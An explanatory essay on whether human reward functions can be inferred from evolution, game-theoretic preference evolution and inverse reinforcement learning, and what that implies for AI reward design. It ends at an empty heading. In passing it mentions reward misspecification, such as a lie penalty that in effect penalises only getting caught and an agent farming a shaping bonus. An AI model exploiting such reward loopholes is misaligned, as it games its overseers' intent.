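# Can the human reward function be inferred from evolution and social learning, and can a reward for general intelligence be specified?

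## Reward, fitness and values: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science with roots in the psychology of animal learning, studies how an agent (an animal, a robot or a program) can learn to act well by trial and error. As the agent acts, it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Much of neuroscience describes people in the same way. On this description, evolution gave the human brain a rule under which some things (eating when hungry, company) count as good and others (pain, thirst) count as bad, and a person's skills, tastes and plans come from a lifetime of learning under that rule.

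The first question is whether the human reward function can be inferred from the natural selection that produced it and the social learning that builds on it. The second is what an engineer would have to specify to give an artificial agent of general ability a reward function of its own. Both depend on terms whose meanings blur in everyday speech, chiefly reward, value and fitness.

### The learning loop

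The Hadza, a group of foragers in Tanzania, like sweet food. *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* (Marlowe et al., 2014) reports that Hadza men and women both rank honey as their favourite food, and that the men often climb tall baobab trees to raid hives of stinging bees. Honey makes up nearly 20 percent of the group's diet (Scientific American, *Honey Makes Up Nearly 20 Percent of Diet in Tanzanian Group*).

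The forager's reward function is the rule that assigns a number to his situation, inner state and actions, and his learning tends to increase that number. Eating honey when hungry gets a high number, and being stung gets a negative one. His policy is the rule by which he chooses actions, such as climbing this tree or walking on. His value function is his learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. A baobab with bees around it brings no reward by itself, but it has high value to an experienced forager because he has learned to expect honey there.

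The best-known account of how values form is temporal difference learning, in which the agent compares its predictions at successive moments. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay on a neuroscience news site, gives the error that drives this learning as

δ = r + V(t+1) − V(t)

where r is the reward just received and V(t) is the value at time t. Suppose honey is worth 10, and a boy sees bees around a baobab for the first time, with no expectations (V = 0). He climbs and eats. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and he raises the value of the sight of bees by some fraction of that, say half, to 5. The next time the error is 5 and the value rises to 7.5. After many climbs the value settles near 10 and the honey produces almost no error, because he saw it coming. The surprise has moved to an earlier moment, when he rounds a hill and the bees come into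 view. If he then climbs and finds the hive empty, the error is about −10 and the value drops.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that an animal's rewards are all internal, because its nervous system generates the reward signal. For the part of the brain that learns, the rest of the body is part of the environment, just as the outside world is. When an animal eats honey, the reward is the internal signal rather than the honey, which is why the tenth mouthful can be less rewarding than the first. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of what neuroscience could contribute to making AI safe, add that the brain's reward has many components (food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and others), whereas the textbook reward is one fixed function of the environment.

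### Four things that people confuse

Fitness is success in leaving copies of one's genes. Natural selection favours it whether or not any animal wants it. A forager cannot sense fitness directly, but he can taste sweetness, which is part of his innate reward function. This function is the set of primary rewards, or innate drives, whose triggers the genome specifies. Singh and colleagues include curiosity and play, which are not bodily needs, because animals explore without first having learned that exploring leads to food.

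Sugar shows how something can remain rewarding when it no longer improves fitness. Marlowe and colleagues describe honey as the most energy-dense food in nature and suggest that human ancestors have eaten it since at least the earliest hominins. For most of that time, a liking for sweetness was a good proxy for getting enough energy. A forager who moved to a city with a shop on every corner would have the same reward function, but his sweet tooth might no longer help him survive or raise children. Mineault and colleagues point out that water stops being rewarding once thirst has gone, perhaps because the body cannot store it well, whereas food never entirely stops being rewarding, because the body can store fat. Some researchers blame that open-ended appetite, together with cheap and very palatable food, for the obesity epidemic.

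A learned reward is something that has become rewarding through experience, such as coins. Mineault and colleagues consider it an open question how the brain builds such rewards from innate ones, and there are at least two possibilities. Coins may be rewarding only as predictors, in which case their appeal is part of the value function and should fade once they stop buying honey. Or the brain may acquire a new standard for judging outcomes. Young songbirds, for example, memorise a tutor's song and then practise against the memory, and their dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected. Learning seems to have given them a reward that does not have to lead to food. An observer who assumes that the forager values coins only as predictors will look for the innate reward behind them, and will miss part of what now drives the forager if coins have become rewarding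 in themselves.

Adult values are what a grown person cares about on reflection, and they come from innate drives, learning and culture together. They can conflict with reward. *Reward Function Design*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the example of someone who refuses a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction. The drug would produce a large reward, but only after the person took it. The decision depends on the learned value function, which the person consults before acting and which rates the plan as bad. Some people even edit their own reward function to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

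A forager who thinks far enough ahead might refuse the drug because he expects addiction to leave him with less reward over the years. His value function would then be forecasting reward as usual, so his refusal would not show that he cares about anything else. A better test is a drug that would keep him blissful into old age while the neighbours raised his children. If he refuses that as well, then either his forecast is wrong or he cares about something other than reward. An engineer who had written his reward function would call this refusal a failure of training, even though the forager would explain it as looking after his children.

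Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses pizza to distinguish seeking reward from collecting a lot of it. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward and do not plan with a model of the world. People plan at least some of the time, so the essay cannot establish what they pursue.

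### Two timescales

Evolution changes the reward function across generations, and learning changes the value function and the policy within a life. Singh and colleagues propose that the reward function should capture what holds across all the environments a species meets, while each individual's value function should capture what holds only in its own. Sugar carried energy in every valley where the forager's ancestors lived, so a liking for it could usefully be encoded in the genome, but he has to find out which baobab has bees this month. Fitness itself could not serve as his learning signal, because the number of his surviving grandchildren is known far too late to help him decide, at age ten, whether to climb.

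One complication is that reward functions change across life stages and social contexts, as Mineault and colleagues note, so even one person has no single static reward function. A fixed rule can account for some of this change if its inputs include age and hormones, since it will then give different rewards at fifteen and at fifty. Learned rewards are harder to account for this way, because the rule itself seems to change. Another complication is culture, which outlasts individuals but is not encoded in the genome. The forager's son may inherit his father's sweet tooth through genes and his father's pride in climbing through years of watching the men of the camp.

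### What "inferring the human reward function" can mean

The phrase covers three different projects, and people who argue about whether it can be done often have different ones in mind.

One goal is to recover the innate drives. A successful account would list what triggers each drive, how strong it is, how quickly it saturates and how the drives combine. Given that list, a model of learning and a description of someone's upbringing, a researcher should be able to predict what that person will come to like. Mineault and colleagues suggest mapping the circuits that feed the dopamine system, estimating rewards from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), or working backwards from recorded error signals. In the last approach, if the error is δ = r + V(t+1) − V(t), then the reward is r = δ − V(t+1) + V(t), so anyone who could measure the error and knew the values V could calculate the reward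 at each moment. In practice, the recorded signals vary from neuron to neuron and depend on the animal's inner state.

Another is to recover adult values. The list of drives is of limited use here, because two people with the same drives and different lives may care about different things. A successful description would be one that the person accepts on reflection and that predicts their choices in situations they have never faced. The main difficulty is that people's stated goals mix ends with means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions, whether learned or written by hand, often mix the two as well, because human beliefs about how best to reach a goal distort them. Our forager says that he wants honey. He may want the taste, food for his children, or the admiration of the camp, and on an ordinary day he would climb the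 same tree for any of these reasons. To tell them apart, we would need to observe him on an unusual day, such as one when the honey is there but his children have already eaten.

The remaining project is to recover a recipe that would produce similar values in another learner. The recipe would combine a set of drives with a way of learning and a kind of upbringing. Mineault and colleagues describe a proposal by Byrnes to reverse-engineer some of the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in an artificial agent. The project succeeds if the new agent develops similar values, so the recipe could work even without hunger. Copying every social drive correctly might not be enough, because the new agent could learn differently or grow up among different examples.

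Progress on one project does not automatically advance the others. Even with a perfect list of human drives, we would need a theory of learning and a person's biography to work out their adult values. Nor could we identify the drives from a perfect account of one person's values, because many combinations of drives and upbringing could produce the same values.

### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes the reward function as a tiny part of an agent's code with an enormous effect on what the agent becomes. A program like AlphaZero, which learned board games by reinforcement, becomes superhuman at winning Reversi if rewarded for winning, and superhuman at losing if the sign of the reward is reversed. Outside board games, nobody knows what to reward.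 A penalty for lying, for example, applies only when somebody detects the lie, so in effect it penalises getting caught.

People are the only known example of general intelligence, and on this view they learn from reward. Byrnes writes that the human reward function leads to compassion and norm-following, "at least, sometimes", and he attributes much of this to innate social drives that he calls sympathy and approval rewards. If he is right, at least one reward function can make a capable agent care about others, and researchers may be able to find out how it works.

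Mineault and colleagues concede that humans wage war, favour their own group and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries, and they recommend copying selected human traits rather than all of them. Byrnes contrasts how easily people learn to drive with the billions spent on teaching machines. A reader replied that the gap comes less from the reward function than from years of everyday experience and from roads and rules that people designed for people. Similarly, parents, laws and neighbours who can retaliate may account for a good part of the kindness that the argument attributes to innate drives.

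### Whether the brain has a reward function at all

Neuroscientists dispute this, and part of the dispute is over what "reinforcement learning" means. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes notes that a broad definition covers anything that follows Thorndike's law of effect, the finding that animals repeat actions with satisfying results. A narrow definition, limited to the algorithms that computer scientists now publish under that name, excludes the brain.

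The more substantial disagreement concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the standard theory, bursts and dips in dopamine neurons' activity are the error δ from the equation above. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* sets out the case against this theory. In some experiments, dopamine climbs steadily during each trial, even in well-trained animals. Under the standard theory, this ramp should disappear with training, because a positive error late in one trial raises the value of earlier moments in the next, which shrinks the late error. Theorists have modified the model to produce stable ramps, but the essay argues that different experiments now need different versions, and that such a flexible family of models is hard to refute. In the rival theory, which Huijeong Jeong and colleagues tested in 2022, animals learn by looking back after a meaningful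 event for whatever came before it, as a diner who falls ill thinks back to the restaurant.

The reply in The Transmitter rests on an experiment in virtual reality. Dopamine briefly rose when researchers teleported mice closer to a reward and briefly fell when they teleported them farther away, as the term V(t+1) − V(t) predicts. According to the reply, the rival model does not reproduce this result and needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a missing reward had a 90 per cent chance of appearing than when it had a 10 per cent chance. Each essay is by a scientist whose laboratory has a stake in the answer.

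Work from 2025 has not ended the argument, though more of it favours the standard theory. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in Nature Neuroscience, argues that new results by Qian, Burrell and colleagues vindicate the theory, provided that theorists compute the error from what the animal believes is happening in the task. In *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, an article in The Transmitter, the Princeton neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw says that a new circuit study also strengthens the theory. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* (2025), however, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues measured the slight movements of head-fixed mice and concluded that dopamine reflects how the animals perform the task, not what they learn from it. An overview in The Transmitter describes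 dopamine neurons that respond to threats and not to rewards. These neurons may still carry prediction errors, but in that case the brain has several such signals, and the textbook account of a single one is a simplification.

In a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), Anne Collins argues that some human learning from reward combines a fast, limited working memory with slow habits that take no account of outcomes. Together they can produce behaviour that looks like reinforcement learning without computing any values. If our forager returns to a tree because he remembers yesterday's honey and because he always goes that way, an observer who inferred his values from his path would be mistaken.

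Inferring rewards from dopamine recordings requires the standard theory of dopamine to be close to correct. Recovering the innate drives by other means, or finding a recipe, requires only that the genome supplies signals, such as sweetness and pain, that steer what a person learns. This can be true whichever theory of dopamine is right.

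## What natural selection implies about rewards, in theory

If a reward function is heritable, and animals that have it leave more offspring than animals that lack it, it will spread. We could therefore try to infer human rewards by describing the conditions in which human ancestors lived, working out which reward function would have left them with the most offspring, and concluding that people have something close to it. Singh and colleagues formalized this reasoning for a learner without rivals. The inference is much harder for creatures whose success depends on one another's behaviour, for which economists have a separate theory.

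### The optimal reward problem

Take a learner A, meaning a particular learning algorithm with particular senses and a particular memory. It lives one life in an environment that chance draws from a distribution P. During that life it learns from a reward function r, one of a set R of candidates, and it leaves behind a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. A fitness function F gives the whole history one score, such as the number of children. The optimal reward function is

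r* = argmax (over r in R) of 𝔼[F(h)]

where the average 𝔼 runs over environments drawn from P and over the histories that A produces in them when it learns from r. To find r* by brute force, a researcher gives the learner each candidate in turn, simulates many lives, averages the fitness and keeps the winner. The learner itself never sees F.

One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which is given exactly when fitness increases, for instance one unit at the birth of each child. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper on the same framework, that r* can by definition never do worse than the fitness-based reward, because the set of candidates includes that reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether another reward does better, and why.

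Engineers now use a formula of the same form. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) applies it to candidate reward functions for controlling machines, and a human operator can supply F.

### A taste for water and a taste for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another throughout the animal's life, but the corners differ from life to life. Eating relieves the animal's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The animal lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each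 situation.

The candidates were 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many outperformed every fitness-based reward. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.5 or 1.0 for having just eaten. The difference of 0.04 between the two negative numbers acts as a penalty for thirst, and the animal's success depended closely on the size of this penalty. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but some made relief from thirst so rewarding that the animal did not eat often enough. The search therefore favoured functions that rewarded relieving thirst, even though drinking never raised fitness directly. Each animal still had to learn where its water was.

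In the other experiment, the food was in two boxes. The animal had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. The search covered 54,000 reward functions. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life, as a crude model of childhood in which nothing the animal did could raise its fitness.

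The best reward function for that condition gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having eaten, −0.01 for being hungry while one box was half open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. An animal with this function therefore opened boxes even when they were empty, which an observer would probably call play. When food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, whereas an animal with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then. It also ran back and forth between the two boxes, which helped because the trip took less time than a box took to close on average. Animals with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

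### Why fitness is a poor reward for a limited learner

The later paper contains a more extreme case. A simulated bird forages in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and each time the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird cannot see the worm until it reaches the end of the right corridor. It plans with a model of the world built by counting how often one thing followed another, and this model does not record which corridors the bird has just checked.

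Over lives of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, while birds that moved at random ate 60.5. The birds rewarded only for eating got stuck because their model kept predicting worms where they had found them before. The best reward function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place, and birds with this function ate 408.7 worms.

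A bird with a better memory would not need the taste for novelty. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran the same task with a bird that keeps track of which corridors could still hold the worm. This bird ate 0.115 worms per step with no bonus for novelty. The forgetful bird, with the best reward they could find for it, ate 0.075, about 65 per cent as many.

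They also made the worm visible and limited how many moves ahead the bird could plan. With no planning, the bird moved at random, so its reward made no difference. With eight or more moves, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, a reward for eating was as good as any other. Between these extremes, a bonus for novelty helped, in some cases as much as planning two moves further ahead. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by maximising the expected number of descendants, but anyone else benefits from caring about intermediate things such as eating and sex.

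The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the environment. Two species could live in the same forest and eat the same diet but need different rewards if only one of them remembers where it has looked for food. Deriving human rewards from ancestral conditions would require knowing how ancestral humans learned, and neuroscientists have not settled how even living mice learn.

The reward function that evolves can also fall short of the best one. Singh and colleagues searched almost exhaustively over a few features they had chosen in advance, and they say they care about rewards that confer an advantage, not about absolute optimality. Natural selection works on whatever variants mutation supplies, so a population can settle on a reward function that no small change improves, even though a very different one would do better.

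The best reward may not be unique. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, searched for reward functions in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions and assigned each a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent received whenever the ball was there. This makes eight possible reward functions. When selection favoured winning points, the surviving function rewarded the agent only when the ball had passed the opponent's paddle. When selection favoured long rallies, the surviving function also rewarded the agent when the ball was in the middle of the screen. When selection favoured losing points, the surviving function gave no reward, and several others did about as well, because an agent that learns nothing loses anyway. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured losing could not have inferred which of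 these rewards the agent had.

### When the rivals evolve too

Only one of the two Pong players had an evolving reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts the definition of the optimal reward to a whole population and notes that when every agent is learning, each agent's environment changes with the behaviour of the others. As a result, the fitness that a given policy brings keeps changing, and so does the reward function that best promotes fitness. A theorist can still look for a motive that is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can beat it.

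In the 1950s the economists Alchian and Friedman argued that firms which fail to maximise profit go out of business, so economists may assume that firms maximise profit. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, reject this reasoning for almost every situation in which people respond to one another. Like Güth and Yaari, who modelled the evolution of fairness in 1992, they use the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people inherit motives rather than actions. People do whatever best satisfies their motives, and their resulting fitness determines how common those motives are in the next generation.

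Suppose two foragers harvest honey from the same grove. One takes x and the other takes y, and each unit is worth 1 − x − y in fitness, because the more they take, the harder the remaining hives are to reach. The first forager's fitness is therefore x(1 − x − y). Economists use the same game to describe two firms choosing how much to produce for one market. If the foragers could make a binding agreement, each would take 1/4 and have a fitness of 0.125.

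Suppose a forager may also like harvesting itself, which adds an amount a per unit harvested to his satisfaction and nothing to his fitness. He maximises x(1 − x − y) + ax, so he takes x = (1 + a − y)/2. If a = 0, he cares only about fitness. The value of a that evolves depends on whether rivals can see each other's motives and on who meets whom.

| | Rivals meet at random | A rare type meets its own kind half the time |
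|---|---|---|
| **Motives hidden** | a = 0: each takes 1/3 and earns 0.111 | a = −1/7, or a partly moral motive: each takes 2/7 and earns 0.122 |
| **Motives visible** | a = 1/5: each takes 0.40 and earns 0.080 | a = 0: each takes 1/3 and earns 0.111 |

When motives are hidden and meetings are random, fitness-maximisers persist. Suppose a mutant with a = 0.1 appears among them. The others cannot see his motive, so they still take 1/3. He takes 0.383 and earns 0.1086 while they earn 0.1111, so his taste dies out. Selection also moves other populations toward fitness-maximising. In a population where everyone else takes 0.40, a fitness-maximiser takes 0.30 and earns 0.09, while the others earn 0.08.

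### Visible motives

If the rival can see the mutant's taste for harvesting, he adjusts to it. When the mutant has a = 0.1, a fitness-maximising rival cuts his harvest to 0.30. The mutant takes 0.40 and earns 0.12, more than he could have earned by caring about fitness alone.

Heifetz and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of a bias. The bias directly distorts the forager's own choice, but small distortions near an optimum barely reduce the payoff, and here the loss is a²/4, or 0.0025. The bias also indirectly makes the rival retreat, and the gain from that is roughly proportional to the bias, at about a/9. For a small enough bias, the gain exceeds the loss. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of bias raises the biased player's actual payoff.

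The taste then spreads until the rivals have it too. If the second forager's taste is b, the two harvests are (1 + 2a − b)/3 and (1 + 2b − a)/3, and the first forager's fitness is

(1 + 2a − b)(1 − a − b)/9

This is highest when a = (1 − b)/4. The same holds for the other forager, so both conditions hold when a = b = 1/5. Each forager then takes 0.40 and earns 0.08, less than before the taste appeared. But a fitness-maximiser in this population would earn even less, 0.071, because each rival would take 0.467 and he would respond by taking only 0.267.

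Visible motives can make people greedy or kind, depending on the game. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a rule for the direction of the bias. The rule multiplies three signs: whether a rival's action helps or harms a player, whether it raises or lowers the return on the player's own effort, and whether the bias makes the player do more or less. In the grove, the rival's harvest harms the forager (minus) and lowers the return on his effort (minus), and a liking for harvesting makes him take more (plus). The product is positive, so the liking evolves. For concern about the other's success, the rule predicts spite in the grove and altruism in a joint hunt, where each hunter's effort makes the other's more productive.

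Which motives evolve also depends on which can arise by mutation. If the foragers could inherit only different attitudes to the rival's fitness, but not a taste for harvesting, they would evolve to count each unit of the rival's fitness as a loss of one third of a unit. They would then each take 0.375 and earn 0.094.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allow any preference to arise, which changes the result. Heifetz and colleagues report that the 2007 paper shows only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are visible. In the overharvested grove, for example, mutants could take 0.40 against everyone else but 0.25 when they recognise each other. They would earn 0.08 against the others and 0.125 among themselves, so they would spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* uses such mimics to challenge the earlier models, but notes that their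 strategies may take more energy to learn and carry out, since larger brains consume more of it. If this lowers the mimics' fitness by more than they gain from their occasional meetings, the simple taste for harvesting survives.

Heifetz and colleagues also analyse partial visibility, where rivals can read each other's motives in a fraction p of encounters and know nothing about them in the rest. In the grove, the stable taste is then 2p/(9 + p), which is 0.105 if rivals can read each other half the time and 0.022 if they can do so one time in ten. Most papers in this literature conclude that motives other than fitness do not evolve without some visibility. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, argues that this conclusion comes from an assumption about each stage of the evolutionary process. If so, hidden motives may be able to differ from fitness more than the grove example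 suggests.

### Like meets like

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assume that individuals cannot see each other's motives, but that individuals of the same kind meet more often than they would by chance. Suppose a rare mutant has a one-in-two chance of meeting another mutant of the same kind. Siblings are the standard example, since a rare gene in one has about an even chance of being in the other. They find that a mixture of selfishness and morality is then stable. An individual with this mixture, whom they call *Homo moralis*, gives some weight to his own fitness and the rest to the fitness he would have if his rival did exactly as he does. Alger and Weibull (2012) state in their working paper that this second, moral weight equals the index of assortativity, which is 1/2 here.

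In the grove, such a person maximises

½ x(1 − x − y) + ½ x(1 − 2x)

and when both foragers do so, each takes 2/7 and earns 0.122. A purely selfish mutant takes 0.343. Half of his meetings are with others like him, who strip the grove along with him, and he earns 0.118. A purely moral mutant takes 1/4 and earns 0.121, because half the time he leaves honey for someone who takes more. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, found a similar contrast in simulations, where individually evolved social rewards did little for cooperation under random matching and a great deal when cooperators met cooperators.

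Other motives lead to the same harvest. An altruist who adds half of his rival's fitness to his own also takes 2/7 when paired with someone like himself, and so does a forager whose dislike of harvesting subtracts 1/7 from his reward for each unit he takes. These motives produce different harvests only when circumstances change. If the rival fell ill and took nothing, the altruist would take 1/2 and the moralist 1/3. If each unit of honey were worth 2 − x − y, the altruists and the moralists would both double their harvests, as selection would favour, but the foragers with the fixed dislike would take too much. A population that harvests in many different groves should therefore evolve a motive that leads to the favoured harvest in each of them.

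Economists disagree about which motive that is. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's central result and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if people can randomise their choices or settle into unequal roles. If they can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) revisit the question in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*.

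Visibility and assortment can also cancel each other out, because visible motives lead foragers to take more and meeting their own kind leads them to take less. If rivals can see each other's motives and a rare type meets its own kind half the time, a mutant with taste a among fitness-maximisers gets (1 − 2a²)/9, which is highest at a = 0. Foragers who care only about fitness and take 1/3 could therefore have evolved among siblings who see each other's motives or among strangers whose motives are hidden.

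### What is known about human ancestors

We therefore can't infer human motives just from knowing that competition with other agents shaped them. In the same grove, with the same fitness function, selection can produce greed, restraint or neither, depending on whose motives each agent could read and which agents met.

It is reasonably certain that human ancestors lived in groups, often near relatives, raised children who grew up slowly, and dealt with the same people again and again. Because relatives lived nearby, people met others like themselves more often than they would have by chance. Repeated dealings matter because they can have the same effect as visible motives. A forager does not need to know his neighbour's motives if he can respond each day to what the neighbour took the day before. Heifetz and colleagues note that, under one of their conditions, which the grove satisfies, this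 daily adjustment leads to the same equilibrium as full knowledge. Faces and voices also reveal some of what people feel. The economist Robert Frank, whom Heifetz and colleagues cite, argues that emotions can be useful as commitments, since someone with a visible temper may not have to fight.

Bones and stone tools do not show how often people saw through a bluff, how freely they chose their partners, or how many of their dealings resembled the grove rather than the joint hunt. Foragers alive today are some guide, but their camps mix close relatives with many unrelated people, and nobody knows how well they represent camps of 100,000 years ago. Language must have made motives more visible, since people learn through gossip about the reputations of others they have never met, but researchers disagree about when language began. All these conditions probably varied from place to place, and selection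 may have favoured motives that respond to the situation over a fixed amount of greed or kindness.

Even if a prediction about a motive were correct, we still wouldn't know whether the motive is innate. Heifetz and colleagues use equations that describe any process in which the motives of successful people become more common. They mention education and imitation as alternatives to genetic inheritance, so a stable motive could be a primary reward or something that each generation teaches the next.

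A defender of the inference can reply that many predictions do not depend on the missing facts. A hungry forager gains by eating whether or not his neighbours can read his motives. In all three tasks that Singh and colleagues studied, the best reward functions rewarded eating, though they differed in other ways. Animals that do not mind injury leave few descendants in almost any environment. Human infants die without care and carry their parents' genes, so a motive to look after them should evolve under almost any assumptions about visibility and matching.

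This reply is right about many of the innate drives on the list, but it establishes only that something is rewarding, not how rewarding it is. In the bird's best reward function, eating had only about a seventh of the weight of novelty, which nobody would have guessed from the fact that birds need worms. The theory also predicts care for infants more safely than care for adult siblings, who share genes but may compete for the same honey. For fairness, envy and concern for strangers, it doesn't predict even the direction of the motive without facts about visibility and matching.

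## What behaviour reveals about the reward behind it

Where evolutionary theory cannot give the strength or direction of a motive, we can try to infer it from what people do. A forager who climbs past stinging bees for honey presumably likes honey more than he dislikes stings, and if we observed enough such choices, we might be able to quantify both.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced this problem to computer science. Inverse reinforcement learning means taking a policy and a description of the environment, and searching for a reward function under which that policy is best. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to teach machines by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists had already been working on much the same problem, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and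 Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields.

### Why there is no unique answer

Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because every action is then as good as any other. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

Suppose a forager moves between a camp and a patch of food. In camp he can walk to the patch or rest. At the patch he can eat and return to camp, or rest. An observer wants to infer the reward for each of these four actions. If the forager always does what is best for him, the observer learns only which action is better in each place. If he sometimes chooses the worse action, and does so more often when the two are close in value, the frequencies of his choices also show how much better one is. That still gives the observer only two numbers, one for each place,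 from which to infer four rewards. Rawat and Rust make the general point that behaviour reveals only differences in value between actions in the same state, so the data always leave one number per state undetermined. They also give a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it in that state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already described this gap. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s', add

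γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. The best policy stays the same. They also proved that, apart from multiplying by a positive number, no other change to the reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

This is because all but one of the added terms cancel. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the additions is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change this total because it depends only on the starting state.

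In the forager's case, let γ = 0.9 and Φ(camp) = 0. The table gives his original rewards and two shaped versions.

| Action | Original reward | Φ(patch) = 5 | Φ(patch) = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from camp to patch | 0 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Eat and return to camp | 1 | −4 | −49 |
| Rest in camp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest at the patch | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |

With the original rewards, one round trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With Φ(patch) = 5, it is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. In every column, the forager does best to walk, eat and walk again. But an observer who settled on the second column would conclude that the forager loves walking, hates eating, and eats only so that he can walk again.

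The forager cannot gain by collecting the 4.5 repeatedly. If he returned from the patch without eating, he would lose 5 on the way back. Discounted to the time he set out for the patch, that loss is 4.5, which cancels the gain. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that lack this structure. If the forager received 4.5 for each arrival and lost nothing on leaving, he would walk back and forth to an empty patch all day.

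Watching the forager learn may not reveal its reward function. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner whose rewards are shaped by a potential makes the same updates as a learner with the original rewards whose initial value estimates come from that potential. Under many ways of choosing actions, an observer could not tell the two apart. A child who enjoys walking to patches could therefore behave exactly like a child born expecting patches to be good. Only the first child has an additional innate drive, so anyone listing innate drives would need to know which child they were watching.

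### Watching the same agent elsewhere

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that this ambiguity does no harm under the standard models of behaviour as long as the inferred reward is used only in the environment where it was inferred. They cannot guarantee that the reward will work elsewhere.

Suppose the path floods, and the forager ends up back in camp whenever he sets out. If the 4.5 was for reaching the patch, he no longer gets it, and the shaping remains harmless. If it was for setting out, he will set out again and again and never eat. Before the flood, setting out always led to the patch, so no observation could have shown whether the 4.5 was for setting out or for reaching the patch.

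The flood can also help an observer. If the forager stays in camp once he knows about it, the observer can rule out the reward for setting out. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) extend the shaping result to all changes in reward that preserve optimal behaviour, and explain in general why combining tasks reduces ambiguity. These results require the agent to keep the same reward function across environments. A person who moves to a new country may acquire new tastes there, and the observer would then be combining evidence about two different reward functions.

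Another remedy is to assume the reward of one action in every state. If we know that resting is worth 0 both in camp and at the patch, we can reject the table's shaped columns, because they make resting at the patch worth −0.5 or −5. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. This lets them separate the pleasure of an episode from the hope of better ones. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is false, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. For a person, it isn't obvious which action would be neutral everywhere, since even rest is pleasant after a climb and boring after a day in bed.

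### If the forager may be irrational

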